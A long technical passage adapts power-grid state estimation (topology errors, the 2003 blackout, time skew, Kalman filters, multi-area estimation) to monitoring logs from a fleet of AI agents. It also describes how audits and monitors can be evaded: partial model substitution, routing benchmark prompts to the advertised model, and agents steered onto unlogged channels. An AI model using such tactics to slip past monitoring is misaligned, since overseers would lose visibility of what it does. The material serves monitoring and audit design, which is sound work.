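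Before the estimator runs, a control-room program called a topology processor rebuilds the map. It reads the reported position of every breaker and switch, merges equipment joined by closed switches into a single bus, and lists the lines connected at both ends. The estimator builds H from that list. If a breaker's position never reaches the control room, H can contain wrong coefficients even though every meter works.

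In the ring of three buses, a power station at bus 1 supplies 60 megawatts, and towns at buses 2 and 3 use 20 and 40. Meters measure the flow on each line and the net power entering at each bus, all with a standard error of 1 megawatt. In the first case below, all the lines are in service but the meter on line 1–3 is stuck at zero. In the second, line 1–3 is open and its meter is right, but the map shows the line in service.

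| Reading | Stuck meter: reading | Stuck meter: residual | Wrong map: reading | Wrong map: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 60 | 33.3 |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 0 | −27.8 | 0 | −33.3 |
| Net power at bus 1 | 60 | 8.3 | 60 | 0 |
| Net power at bus 2 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Net power at bus 3 | −40 | −8.3 | −40 | 0 |

With the wrong map, the estimator puts 27 megawatts on line 1–2, which is actually carrying 60, and 33 megawatts on the open line. If line 1–2 could safely carry only 50, the estimate would hide an overload. All three flow meters have normalised residuals of magnitude 36.5, so the usual method of repeatedly removing the reading with the largest residual would start by discarding a correct one.

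### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

A wrong map helped to disable a regional estimator on the day of the 2003 blackout. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for a region that included northern Ohio, where the blackout began. It normally ran its estimator every five minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed what happened:

| Time | Event |
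|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimate fits the readings badly. A line belonging to the utility Cinergy is out of service, but nobody has yet linked its status to MISO's estimator. |
| 13:00 | An analyst corrects the status and gets a good solution, but forgets to turn the five-minute trigger back on, and goes to lunch. |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generator in northern Ohio, shuts down. |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips. It lies in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, and MISO's estimator has no automatic link to its status. |
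| About 14:40 | MISO staff discover that the trigger is off and turn it on. The estimator fails to solve. |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line. The operator replies, wrongly, that it is in service. |
| About 15:29 | The operator calls PJM. They establish that the line has tripped, and with the corrected map the estimator solves. |
| 15:41 | The software that simulates further losses of lines and generators works again. |
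| 16:04 | Both programs are back in full automatic operation. |
| 16:06 | The cascade begins. |

Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line mattered only because it stopped MISO's estimator from working. The investigators found that the loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines failed first. Without an estimate, MISO couldn't tell that, with Eastlake 5 down, losing one more major line would overload others, so it couldn't warn FirstEnergy.

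It is hard to say how much a warning would have helped. In the investigators' simulations, the system became insecure at 15:05, when FirstEnergy lost a major line. By about 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron may have been the only way left to avoid the blackout. A working estimator could have given operators up to 40 minutes to act before then. But FirstEnergy's alarms had failed without its operators noticing, and the company didn't run its own simulations. MISO also regarded its estimator as still under development.

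MISO's staff knew from the failed solution that something was wrong, but they took about 50 minutes to find the cause. The engineer spent 20 of those minutes trying to solve the equations with the wrong line status. They couldn't determine from the residuals whether the line was in service, so they had to phone the organisation that knew.

### How often control rooms lose their estimators

Estimators still fail, though the consequences have been much milder. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, includes an analysis of control-system failures in its *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024). Between 2019 and 2023, organisations reported 263 failures that lasted at least 30 minutes. In 89 of them, the control room lost its estimator or the software that simulates further outages. None of the 263 led to a loss of generators, lines or customers' supply.

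Software caused 49 of the 89 failures and maintenance another 27. The software category includes modelling problems, bugs and corrupted databases, so the figures don't show how many failures came from a wrong map. The total is also an undercount, because since April 2019 organisations have had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control, and many now have round-the-clock support teams that fix an estimator within 30 minutes.

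Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the Texas estimator converged in more than 99.98% of runs in 2025, even though the telemetry points most important to it were available only 92.4% of the time. Redundancy makes this possible. But convergence means only that the software found a solution, which it can do even when the map is wrong. In the ring, for example, the estimator converges with either map.

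### A provider missing from the map

The same error in the example fleet would be an unknown provider. Suppose provider C, which the monitor has never heard of, sends 12 thousand actions an hour to host P. P correctly reports 102 thousand instead of 90. The gateway doesn't carry C's traffic, and the other seven logs are exactly right. In thousands:

| Log | Reading | Estimated value | Residual | Normalised residual |
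|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 100 | 102.4 | −2.4 | −3.51 |
| Provider B | 100 | 102.4 | −2.4 | −3.51 |
| Host P | 102 | 96.4 | 5.6 | 8.20 |
| Host Q | 110 | 108.4 | 1.6 | 2.34 |
| Gateway, A to P | 60 | 63.2 | −3.2 | −4.38 |
| Gateway, A to Q | 40 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| Gateway, B to P | 30 | 33.2 | −3.2 | −4.38 |
| Gateway, B to Q | 70 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 1.10 |

P's total has by far the largest normalised residual, so the standard procedure deletes it. The remaining seven logs then agree perfectly, and the monitor gets the right count for each of the four routes it knows about. But its estimate of the fleet's total is 200 thousand actions, when the true number is 212 thousand, because P's total was the only evidence that C existed. Correcting the log instead of deleting it would have the same effect, because the formula would change P's total from 102 thousand to 90 thousand.

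With fewer logs, C's actions could be wrongly attributed to another sender. If the monitor has only the four totals and the gateway's count from A to P, all four totals have normalised residuals with a magnitude of 6. If the monitor broke the tie by dropping A's total, it would estimate that A had sent 112 thousand actions. A could then be suspected of any damage C's agents were doing on P.

The monitor could instead add C to the map as a fifth unknown. The estimate for C is then 12 thousand actions, with a standard error of about 1.5 thousand, and every residual is zero. But the monitor can't tell from these logs whether C exists or P overcounted by 12 thousand. Both explanations fit perfectly, because an unknown provider that uses only P affects the same single reading as an error at P.

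Logs from later hours may help explain the excess. If P is recording retries as new actions, the excess should rise and fall with the known traffic. If that traffic drops from 90 to 60 thousand actions, a proportional overcount would shrink from 12 to 8 thousand, whereas C's agents might still send 12 thousand. This is only suggestive, since C's customers could keep the same working hours as everyone else's. It would be quicker to ask P which accounts the 102 thousand actions came from. A monitor should therefore treat a rejected log as a reason to ask questions, and keep the log's original reading.

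### How engineers test the map

Grid engineers have an advantage here, because a wrong line status usually affects several readings in a recognisable pattern. In the ring, a stuck meter spoils one reading. If line 1–3 is open but the map shows it closed, the equations are wrong for three: the flow on the line and the net power at both ends. In general,

z = Hx + mf + e

where f is the flow that the map wrongly includes or leaves out. The list m has an entry of 1 or −1 for each reading that would contain this flow, depending on its direction, and 0 for the others. The residuals are then

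r = S(mf + e)

The software can calculate Sm for every line before any readings arrive. If the residuals are close to a multiple of Sm for one line, that line's status is probably wrong. In the earlier table, the wrong-map residuals are equal in size on all three flows and zero at the buses, a pattern that no single faulty meter would produce.

*Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* describes three ways to find topology errors (mistakes in the assumed map), including normalised residuals and hypothesis tests. Normalised residuals can detect these errors without a list of possible maps, but they can easily identify the wrong cause, because a topology error looks like several bad readings that are consistent with one another. Hypothesis tests can help distinguish a wrong map from a bad meter, but someone has to supply the alternative maps to test.

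In the remaining approach, the software estimates the switch positions along with the rest of the grid's state. A closed switch has the same voltage on both sides, and an open one carries no power. The software can estimate the power through a suspect switch and check which condition holds. This avoids estimating the state separately for every combination of positions, but it needs a list of the switches and enough extra readings to determine the new unknowns.

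A utility has lists of its lines and switches because it built or approved them. Its operators may not know whether a line is in service, but they rarely need to check whether an unknown company has connected a new one. In an AI fleet, the most important connection may be one that nobody listed.

A monitor could add general-purpose unknowns, such as "actions on P from anyone not on the map". In the example fleet, adding one for each host, and one for each provider's actions on unlisted hosts, would give eight unknowns for eight logs. Any set of readings would then fit perfectly, so the monitor could no longer detect a faulty log. Testing these unknowns one at a time, after a residual has triggered an alarm, would work better.

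### What changes the map of a fleet

An engineer who connects a new power line needs months of planning. A developer can give an agent a new tool in minutes. Several ordinary changes would make accurate logs look wrong:

| Change | What the monitor would see | Innocent fault with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| A's agents get a tool on an unlisted host | A's total is too high | A counts some actions twice |
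| Some of A's agents reach P without using the gateway | The gateway's count from A to P is too low | The gateway loses records |
| A reseller of A's models reports its own total | The providers' totals together exceed the hosts' | A provider counts retries |
| A's agents delegate work to B's agents | A's total is too high | A counts some actions twice |
| A provider replaces the model behind its interface | Nothing in the counts | None |

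Resold access can confuse a monitor because two sellers count the same action. Suppose a reseller reports 15 thousand actions that provider A has already counted. A monitor that treats the reseller as a third provider will find 215 thousand actions at the providers and 200 thousand at the hosts, even though every log is correct. The map should show the reseller as a customer of A, but the monitor would need the reseller or A to disclose that.

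Delegation raises a harder question about responsibility. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines delegation as passing a task, and part of the agent's information, to a sub-agent with its own working context. Suppose A's agents delegate 12,000 of their file writes on P to agents that run on B's model. A still logs the 100,000 actions its agents requested. B logs 112,000, and the gateway counts 48,000 from A to P and 42,000 from B to P.

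A's total now has a normalised residual of 8.20, the same as P's in the example with C. Deleting that total leaves correct figures for how many writes each provider's models carried out, but it removes the only sign that A's agents ordered 12 thousand of them. If some of those writes were harmful, the monitor would look for the cause at B.

Current agent logs often lack the information needed to settle such questions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing records of agents' work through a monitoring program. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. On a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

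Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness, the software that runs between calls to the model, should write a record whenever information moves between parts of the system. For a delegation, the record would state which component acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. Ordinary code could then check that a sub-agent's permissions don't exceed those of the agent that delegated to it. The harness would also store a hash of each tool's description when it loads the tools, so a new or altered tool would change the record.

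These records could partly do for a fleet what breaker positions do for a grid. A program could read them each hour and add a route to the map when an agent gains a tool or starts to delegate. Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs with injected faults, and report that it caught violations that logs of tool calls alone missed. But like the signed logs described earlier, these records are only as reliable as the software that writes them, and an attacker could still steer an agent onto a channel that nobody logs. C's harness would produce no records for the monitor, because nobody would have asked C for them.

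### Detecting a substituted model

When a model is changed without notice, every route and count stays the same, but any coefficient that depends on the model, such as the rate of misbehaviour, changes. Grid engineers call a wrong constant, such as an outdated figure for a line's electrical properties, a parameter error. Such an error affects only the readings whose equations contain that constant.

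The two versions in the earlier example have misbehaviour rates of 1% and 3%. If the monitor believes that A uses only the first, but A has moved a fifth of its 100,000 actions to the second, the monitor will expect about 1,000 bad actions and find about 1,400, which is far too many to be chance. But the count would be the same if A had kept using only the first version and that version's rate had risen to 1.4%, perhaps because customers were giving it different work. To distinguish a change of version from a change in the rate, the monitor needs evidence about which version is answering.

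*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes why a provider might substitute a model without saying so. The provider can save money by running a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its numbers less precisely. It may also reroute requests to another version when the advertised one is busy. The monitor's map then shows the wrong model, whether the provider is dishonestly saving money or rerouting requests, which may be routine.

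The basic test sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and compares the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They measured the difference between the two distributions of text with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes they tried. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution from the weights Meta had released.

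A different distribution doesn't prove that the provider has swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also change the output through settings they don't document. These include the temperature (how much randomness there is in the choice of words), penalties for repetition and default system prompts. An auditor who compares replies with a single reference copy could mistake any of these for a substitution. *API-TAIL* therefore tests whether the replies fit any of a range of legitimate settings.

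Its design relies on the difference between a small change to every reply and a large change to a few. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 replies by how unusual they would be for the advertised model. For that model, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 10 replies in 1,000 score above 2.33. The figures below assume normally distributed scores:

| What the provider does | Mean score | Replies above 2.33 |
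|---|---|---|
| Serves the advertised model with the reference settings | 0 | 10 |
| Uses a setting that raises every score by 0.1 | 0.1 | 13 |
| Sends 5% of requests to a model whose scores are 2 higher | 0.1 | 28 |

The number of very unusual replies can distinguish the honest change from the substitution, though the mean can't. When the provider is honest, that number varies by chance by only about 3. TokenRhythm Technologies reports that its test detects low rates of substitution with few queries and keeps false alarms under control across a variety of honest providers. It also reports that the test does better than earlier kinds, including ones based on the maximum mean discrepancy, when all of them allow for the same range of settings.

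Sending only some requests to a cheaper model is a good way to evade a test based only on averages. If a provider diverts 5% of requests, the average shifts by a twentieth as much as it would with a complete swap, and the auditor needs about 400 times as many replies to detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines this tactic and others. A provider can recognise a well-known benchmark and send those prompts to the advertised model. It can also withhold information that would make an audit easier, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words.

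For a fleet monitor, the best test prompts would therefore look like ordinary customers' requests and come from ordinary accounts. The monitor would also need a trusted reference to compare replies with. For an open-weight model, it can run its own copy and calculate how unusual each reply is. For a closed model, the company that made it may be the only source of genuine replies. An outside monitor could then check whether a reseller was serving that company's model, but it would have little to compare with if the company itself switched models. It could compare new replies with old ones it had saved, which would reveal that something had changed but not what.

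## Logs that arrive at different times

The grid's tests also assume that all the readings describe the same moment, which is never quite true. *Electric Power Network State Tracking from Multirate Measurements* (Alcaide-Moreno, Fuerte-Esquivel and colleagues, 2017) describes how ordinary readings reach a control room. Equipment in each substation reads the meters in turn, in a cycle of about a second, and stores the values. It sends them every two to five seconds, and they usually arrive within half a second. The estimator then treats readings from different moments as simultaneous, a problem engineers call time skew.

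Skew usually does little harm because the error it causes is roughly the time difference multiplied by how fast the quantity is changing. If a town's demand rises by 60 megawatts over an hour, a reading that is five seconds old is wrong by less than 0.1 megawatts, well below the meter's standard error of 1 megawatt. *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (Katanic, Lygeros and Hug, 2022) calls this a quasi-static regime, in which one snapshot is enough for tasks such as simulating the loss of a line.

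The approximation fails when the state changes suddenly. In the ring of three buses, if line 1–3 opens, the flow on line 1–2 jumps from 27 to 60 megawatts. If the meter on line 1–2 took its reading just before the outage and the other meters took theirs just after, that reading is 33 megawatts too low for the new state, even though every meter works. In *Test for Non-Synchronized Errors of State Estimation Using Real Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used measurements from part of the North American grid and found that the error from skew rises rapidly when power starts to oscillate.

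Skew can also make the chi-squared test raise false alarms. Cooper, Bretas and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Error Modeling for Non-Linear State Estimation With Unsynchronized SCADA and µPMU Measurements*, simulated a local grid with 33 buses for six hours. Demand varied at random, no meter was faulty, and the conventional readings arrived as far apart as the sampling rate allowed. The table gives the share of false alarms:

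| Time between readings from a meter | 195 measurements, fixed weights | 195 measurements, weights reduced with age | 180 measurements, fixed weights | 180 measurements, weights reduced with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3% | 0% | 47.2% | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 11.8% | 0% | 64.5% | 5.2% |
| 4 seconds | 32.2% | 1.0% | 81.2% | 12.8% |

The remedy is to increase a reading's variance as it ages, by the amount demand is likely to have changed since the meter took it. This also reduced the error in the estimated voltages by 38% in a case with moderate skew. But a larger variance makes real faults harder to detect, and Cooper and colleagues don't report how many would go undetected with the new weights.

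### Satellite-timed meters

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) largely remove the problem where operators have installed them, because they timestamp every reading by satellite. They typically report 30 to 60 times a second, while conventional systems report once every four to six seconds, according to ISGAN's *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area*.

Measuring voltage angles also requires accurate timing. A 60-hertz wave goes through 21,600 degrees a second, so a clock error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by about 0.02 degrees. Goldstein (2018), in *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems*, gives the maximum permitted error as 1%, counting errors in magnitude and angle together. A clock error of about 26 microseconds would reach that limit by itself.

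If PMUs alone make a grid observable, its equations become linear and the estimator can solve them in one step. *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation* (Zhao, Netto and colleagues, 2020) lists several high-voltage networks where this is possible, including New England's 345-kilovolt grid. Elsewhere, operators have to combine a few fast meters with many slow ones.

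Jovicic and Hug combine the slow readings with the PMU readings in a single calculation. They use the measured voltage and power at a bus to write a linear relation between its voltage and current, so both kinds of reading fit into the same linear equations. *Research Needs for Realization of Zero-Carbon Power Grids with Selected Case Studies* (2022) describes another approach, which is to estimate the state separately from each kind of meter and take a weighted average of the estimates.

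Neither approach makes an old reading current. Oh (2017), in *Situational Awareness with PMUs and SCADA*, warns that an estimator combining new PMU readings with old conventional ones after a sudden change can assign all the disagreement to the buses without PMUs. Oh's method therefore reduces the weight of old readings exponentially with age.

Alcaide-Moreno and colleagues use each slow reading only in the estimator's first run after it arrives, then use forecasts until the next one. If the slow readings are timestamped, the estimator can wait about three seconds and sort them by when the meters took them. A GPS receiver for the substation equipment cost about $20 in 2017. Timestamps would be cheap for AI logs too, but timestamps from different organisations are comparable only if their clocks are synchronised.

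### Using the previous state as evidence

A static estimator starts again with every set of readings. A forecasting-aided estimator also uses its previous estimate, usually by means of a Kalman filter. Asefi, Mitrovic and colleagues (2022), in *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation and Machine Learning*, set out the steps, which for linear measurements are:

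1. Forecast the state from the previous estimate and recent trends: x̃ = Ax̂ + g. The forecast's covariance is P = AP̂Aᵀ + Q, where P̂ is the covariance of the previous estimate and Q allows for unpredictable change.
2. Compare the new readings with the forecast: ν = z − Hx̃. These differences are called innovations, and their covariance is HPHᵀ + R.
3. Correct the forecast: x̂ = x̃ + Kν, where K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + R)⁻¹.

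The matrix K gives the readings more influence when the forecast is uncertain and less when the readings are.

A dynamic estimator replaces the trend with physical equations for how generators and their controls behave, and it can track quantities such as a rotor's speed. According to Zhao and colleagues, it needs 30 to 240 readings a second, and no company sold software for it in 2020. The equations add redundancy. In Katanic and colleagues' model, each generator adds nine unknowns but eleven equations at each moment.

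A forecast can help a fleet monitor check a log that it can't check against other logs. Suppose the monitor has the four totals and the gateway's count from A to P, which reads 50 thousand when it should read 60 thousand. The residual is zero because the count is a critical measurement. But if the previous hours give a forecast of 60 thousand with a standard error of 3 thousand, the innovation is −10 thousand. Its standard deviation is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 thousand, so the reading is about 3.2 standard deviations below the forecast.

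The monitor should make this comparison before it updates the estimate. Otherwise, the filter would give the count 90% of the weight and estimate 51 thousand, and the error would carry into the next forecast. Alcaide-Moreno and colleagues test innovations before the update for the same reason.

### Distinguishing a fault from a real change

The count from A to P could also have fallen because A's customers started using Q instead. An innovation shows only that the forecast and the reading disagree. To find the cause, the monitor has to look at which logs changed together:

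| Event | Logs that depart from their forecasts | Do the logs still agree with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| A sends 10 thousand extra actions to P | A's total, P's total and the gateway's count from A to P | Yes |
| The gateway overcounts A to P by 10 thousand | The gateway's count from A to P | No |
| An unknown provider sends 10 thousand actions to P | P's total | No |
| A classifier that every holder uses starts to miss 20% of actions | All eight | Yes |

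Innovations can therefore expose shared errors that leave no residuals, provided the errors start suddenly. If the classifier had always missed 20%, the forecasts would be too low by the same proportion, so the innovations wouldn't reveal the error. Even if the classifier suddenly started missing 20%, the change would look the same as a real 20% drop in activity. To tell them apart, the monitor would need a count that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the number of requests the providers billed.

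Grid operators have the same difficulty. A sudden change in demand moves all the readings consistently, so the chi-squared test on residuals doesn't detect it. A carefully falsified set of readings also leaves the residuals unchanged. Asefi and colleagues explain that the two produce similar innovations, and they use machine learning to distinguish them.

A simpler approach uses PMU readings to decide whether to accept unexpected slow readings. Alcaide-Moreno and colleagues check whether the PMU readings have jumped from one sample to the next. If they have, the software treats large gaps between the slow readings and their forecasts as a real change, and marks its estimates as insufficiently accurate for a few seconds. If they haven't, it rejects any slow reading that is too far from its forecast. The method needs sound PMU readings, so it assumes that other software has already cleaned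 them.

Topology errors add a third possible cause. *Identification of Multi Simultaneous Anomalies by Innovation Graph Approach* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2005) gives a five-bus example in which all three problems occur at once. A line carrying 21 megawatts opens, a load of about the same size disconnects at one end, and the line's meter still reads 21 megawatts. The meter's innovation is only 0.08 megawatts, so the reading seems normal.

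The method relies on forecasts and sound readings both satisfying the current law, so the differences between them, called innovations, must satisfy it too. The lost load produces an innovation of about 21 megawatts at its own bus and a matching one at the generator that balances the grid. Once the method accounts for these, the line's reading disagrees with the others by 21 megawatts, which identifies the faulty meter. The line's flow, corrected using the other innovations, is 0.25% of its forecast, while the other lines carry between 71% and 103% of theirs, so the software classifies the line as open. The example shows how the method works, but not how often it would succeed on a large grid.

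A fleet monitor could use the part of this method that needs only Kirchhoff's current law, but not the step that identifies the open line, because that step also needs Kirchhoff's voltage law.

### A clock difference in the example fleet

Suppose A's hourly window closes 15 minutes early, so its count for 12:00 to 13:00 covers 11:45 to 12:45. If A's hourly traffic is growing by 20 thousand actions every hour, A reports 95 thousand actions instead of 100 thousand, although it has counted every action correctly.

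With the four totals and the gateway's count from A to P, the normalised residuals of the totals are all 2.5 in size, below the usual threshold of 3. But the sum of squares, J, is 6.25, above its 5% limit of 3.84. The J test therefore flags a harmless clock difference as a fault, while the residual test does not. With only one spare log, J is the square of the normalised residual, so the tests disagree only because the J test raises an alarm at a smaller residual.

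With all eight logs, both tests raise an alarm. A's total has the largest normalised residual, −3.4, and the usual correction adds the missing 5 thousand. The corrected number is right, but it would be wrong to conclude from the correction that records were lost.

Later hours can reveal the cause. If A's hourly traffic falls by 20 thousand each hour in the evening, the same clock difference makes its total 5 thousand too high. Lost records would make the total too low whether traffic is rising or falling. The monitor can therefore add A's clock offset to the state as an unknown and estimate it from how the discrepancy changes with traffic growth. *Smart Grid State Estimation with PMUs Time Synchronization Errors* (2019) does something similar for grids, estimating the offset and drift of PMU clocks together with the state.

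If only A's clock is in doubt, we can estimate its offset from one hour in which traffic grows by 20 thousand, with a standard error of about six minutes. Using ten hours in which traffic rises or falls that fast reduces the standard error to about two minutes. Hours with steady traffic don't help, because the offset then has no effect on the count.

### Why AI records come late

Time skew in AI logs can be much longer than a few seconds, partly because agents' tasks can last for hours. Suppose A counts all of a task's actions when the task ends, while P counts each one as it happens. If tasks last two hours and their actions are evenly spread, A counts the average action an hour late. This delay doesn't affect A's total while traffic is steady. If traffic grows by 20 thousand an hour each hour, A's total would be 20 thousand too low, four times the error from the clock difference.

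A retry can cause the same action to be logged in different hours. An agent might send a request at 12:59, get no answer and send it again at 13:01. If both attempts carry the same identifier, P can avoid carrying out the action twice, and every log can record it under the time of the first attempt. A log holder may also send a batch of records twice if it doesn't receive confirmation that the first copy arrived. The monitor can discard the second copy if the records are numbered.

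A host that reports in batches may send nothing for several hours, and the monitor shouldn't enter the missing total as zero. In the five-log fleet, it can leave out P's total and still determine the state from the other four logs, but then it has no spare log to check them against. It could publish a provisional estimate and revise it when P's batch arrives. A late batch may also go unnoticed if the monitor keeps using the previous reading. Heydtmann (2006) found that a simple linear prediction could identify late grid readings, but only when the readings had little noise and the grid was changing slowly.

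Incident reports can take even longer, because people may discover the harm weeks after the action. The latest week will therefore nearly always look safer than it was. If half of all incidents are usually reported within a week, the estimate from 40 reports after one week is about 80 incidents, with a standard error of about 13. This correction assumes that delays haven't changed, so the estimate would be too low if people took longer to notice a new kind of harm.

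Model updates can also make the forecast out of date, even when the logs arrive on time. Suppose an update raises A's misbehaviour rate overnight from 1% to 3%, or from 1,000 bad actions an hour to 3,000. A monitor that forecasts no change, and gives its forecast four times the weight of the new reading, would estimate 1,400 in the first hour and only about 2,340 in the fifth. If A announces the update, the monitor can increase Q for that night so that new readings get more weight. If A doesn't announce it, a large innovation may be the first sign.

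### Putting events in order without a shared clock

Investigators often need to know the order of events as well as their number. Siddharth and colleagues use traces to connect an agent's wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call that produced it. When the records come from several organisations, clock errors can give an effect an earlier timestamp than its cause.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a solution in 1978, called a logical clock. Each organisation keeps a counter, increases it by one at every event and includes the current number in every message. A receiver sets its counter to one more than the larger of its current number and the number in the message. An event that could have influenced another through these messages always has the lower number.

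However, a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first, because two events with no messages between them can be numbered in either order. A vector clock removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate counter for every organisation. One event could have influenced another only if none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower, so if each event has a higher counter somewhere, neither could have influenced the other. Every message has to carry all the counters, which would mean 70 numbers for 20 providers and 50 hosts.

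Even ordinary timestamps contain some information about order. Suppose A logs a request at 14:00:05 and the reply at 14:00:07, while P logs the action at 14:00:02. The action must have happened between the request and the reply, so P's clock is between three and five seconds behind A's.

A consistent snapshot is the useful tool for counts, and Lamport and K. Mani Chandy published a method for taking one in 1985. One participant records its state and sends a marker along every connection. Every other participant records its state when it first receives a marker, then passes markers on. Messages that reach a participant after it records its state, but before the marker on the same connection, count as in transit. The combined snapshot may not match the system's state at any single instant, but it doesn't include a message's arrival without its sending.

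In the fleet, a snapshot might show that A has sent 1,000,000 requests to P since the logs began, that P has received 999,700 and that 300 are in transit. These numbers balance exactly, even if A's and P's clocks differ by 15 minutes. Subtracting an earlier snapshot gives the traffic between the two snapshots.

The original method requires each connection to deliver messages in order, but requests that travel in parallel through a gateway may arrive out of order. It would be simpler for A to label each request with the hour it was sent, and for P to count requests by that label instead of by its own clock. Both would then count the same requests for each hour, and the discrepancy of 5 thousand would disappear.

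All of these methods require organisations to pass on and store each other's labels. They cover only events that messages connect, so they can't show when an agent reused a document already in its memory. They also don't shorten the wait for incident reports that haven't been written yet.

### When a monitor can treat the fleet as steady

A monitor can ignore skew if the time difference multiplied by the growth in traffic is well below the standard error of the log. If the difference is 15 minutes and traffic grows by 2,000 actions an hour each hour, the error is 500 actions, half the standard error of a log in the example fleet. If traffic grows by 20,000 instead, the error is five times the standard error, and the monitor has to correct the clocks.

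Daily totals are much less sensitive to differences between the clocks, because most actions fall in the same day on either clock. If A's traffic is 3,000 actions an hour higher at the end of the day than at the start, a 15-minute difference changes the daily total by 750 actions. But a monitor using daily totals could take a day to detect a fault.

A behaviour rate has to stay steady for as long as the slowest record takes to arrive. If incident reports take a month and A changes its model every two weeks, the reports that arrive this week may describe two or three different models. The monitor can still match each report to the right model if it gives the time of the original action and the model version, but the monitor will learn how often a model caused harm only after A has replaced it.

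## Combining logs that belong to different organisations

Labelled requests and synchronised clocks help only if log holders share their records, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to. Grid operators face a milder version of this problem, because a large grid spans the territories of several operators. Kekatos and Giannakis explain that the operators can't send every reading to one computer because there are too many to process in real time and regional disclosure policies restrict sharing. Multi-area state estimation lets each operator keep its readings and still obtain the estimate that all the readings together would give.

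### How separate areas reach one estimate

Kekatos and Giannakis divide a 14-bus test network into four areas that overlap slightly. One area covers buses 3, 4, 7 and 8, but it also has meters on the lines from 4 to 5 and from 7 to 9. Those readings depend on the voltages at buses 5 and 9, which lie in neighbouring areas. Two areas therefore estimate each of these voltages, and their estimates have to match. The areas bring them together in rounds:

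1. Each area estimates its own state by least squares, using its own readings and a target for each shared value. The target enters the calculation as a pseudo-measurement.
2. Neighbours send each other their new estimates of the shared values.
3. Each area updates its targets and returns to the first step, until the neighbours agree.

When two areas share a value, the rule for the target is

new target = old target + neighbour's new estimate − average of the two previous estimates

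Suppose one area's readings put a shared voltage angle at 10 degrees, with a standard error of 1, and its neighbour's readings put it at 13, with a standard error of 2. Least squares on the combined readings would give the first figure four times the weight of the second, for an estimate of 10.6. If both targets start at 11.5 and have a weight of 0.5, the rounds go like this:

| Round | First area's estimate | Second area's estimate |
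|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.50 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 10.67 | 11.33 |
| 3 | 10.69 | 10.94 |
| 4 | 10.68 | 10.74 |
| 5 | 10.65 | 10.65 |

Further rounds bring both estimates to 10.6, whereas a plain average would have given 11.5. The more accurate area has more influence because the targets accumulate past disagreements, even though the areas don't exchange information about how accurate their readings are.

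The areas exchange only these shared values, not their readings or their parts of H. Each area can also look for faulty readings as it goes, using the penalty method described earlier, and keep its list of suspected faults to itself. Kekatos and Giannakis tested the method on three networks. The table gives the rounds needed to reach the accuracy that the meters allowed, and the average standard error of the voltages as a fraction of their nominal value:

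| Network | Areas | Rounds | Error if each area works alone | Error if the areas cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 4 | 10–15 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 |
| 118 buses | 3 | 5–10 | 0.00040 | 0.00022 |
| 4,200 buses | 300 | about 10 | not reported | not reported |

An earlier distributed method took about 10,000 rounds on the 14-bus network. The new method needed fewer than 20 rounds on the largest network, even when 10% of the readings were bad.

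An area doesn't have to be observable on its own. In one test, the researchers removed a meter so that one area could no longer determine the voltage at one of its buses. A neighbouring area had a meter on a line to that bus, and the method still converged to the right answer. However, if all the readings together don't determine the state, the areas converge to one of the many states that fit them.

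Zhou and colleagues later adapted the idea to local distribution grids. They divide a grid into branches, each with its own monitoring system, which works with the operator's central computer instead of with its neighbours. They write that their method solves the least-squares problem exactly, while most earlier multi-area methods for these grids solved it only approximately. In a simulation where demand and solar output changed every second, one small correction per second was enough to track them.

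### What the log holders would reveal

In the example fleet, each provider and host could be an area. A's state would be the counts on its two routes, and P's would be the counts on the two routes that end there, so both would estimate the count from A to P. Neither could do this alone, because each has one total for two unknowns. If the gateway's count from A to P were added, the organisations would reach the same estimates as a monitor that held all five logs.

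Without the gateway, if every estimate started at zero, the four organisations would agree on the smallest-sum-of-squares answer described earlier, which is wrong by 15 thousand on every route. Their agreement would show only that the exchange had finished. Someone would still have to run the rank test on the whole fleet first, which requires a shared description of what each log counts.

The method also keeps less information private in a fleet than in a grid. Grid areas share only the values along their borders, but every route in the fleet connects a provider to a host, so the organisations would exchange estimates of the entire state. Only finer details, such as how A's traffic divides between its model versions, would stay inside one company.

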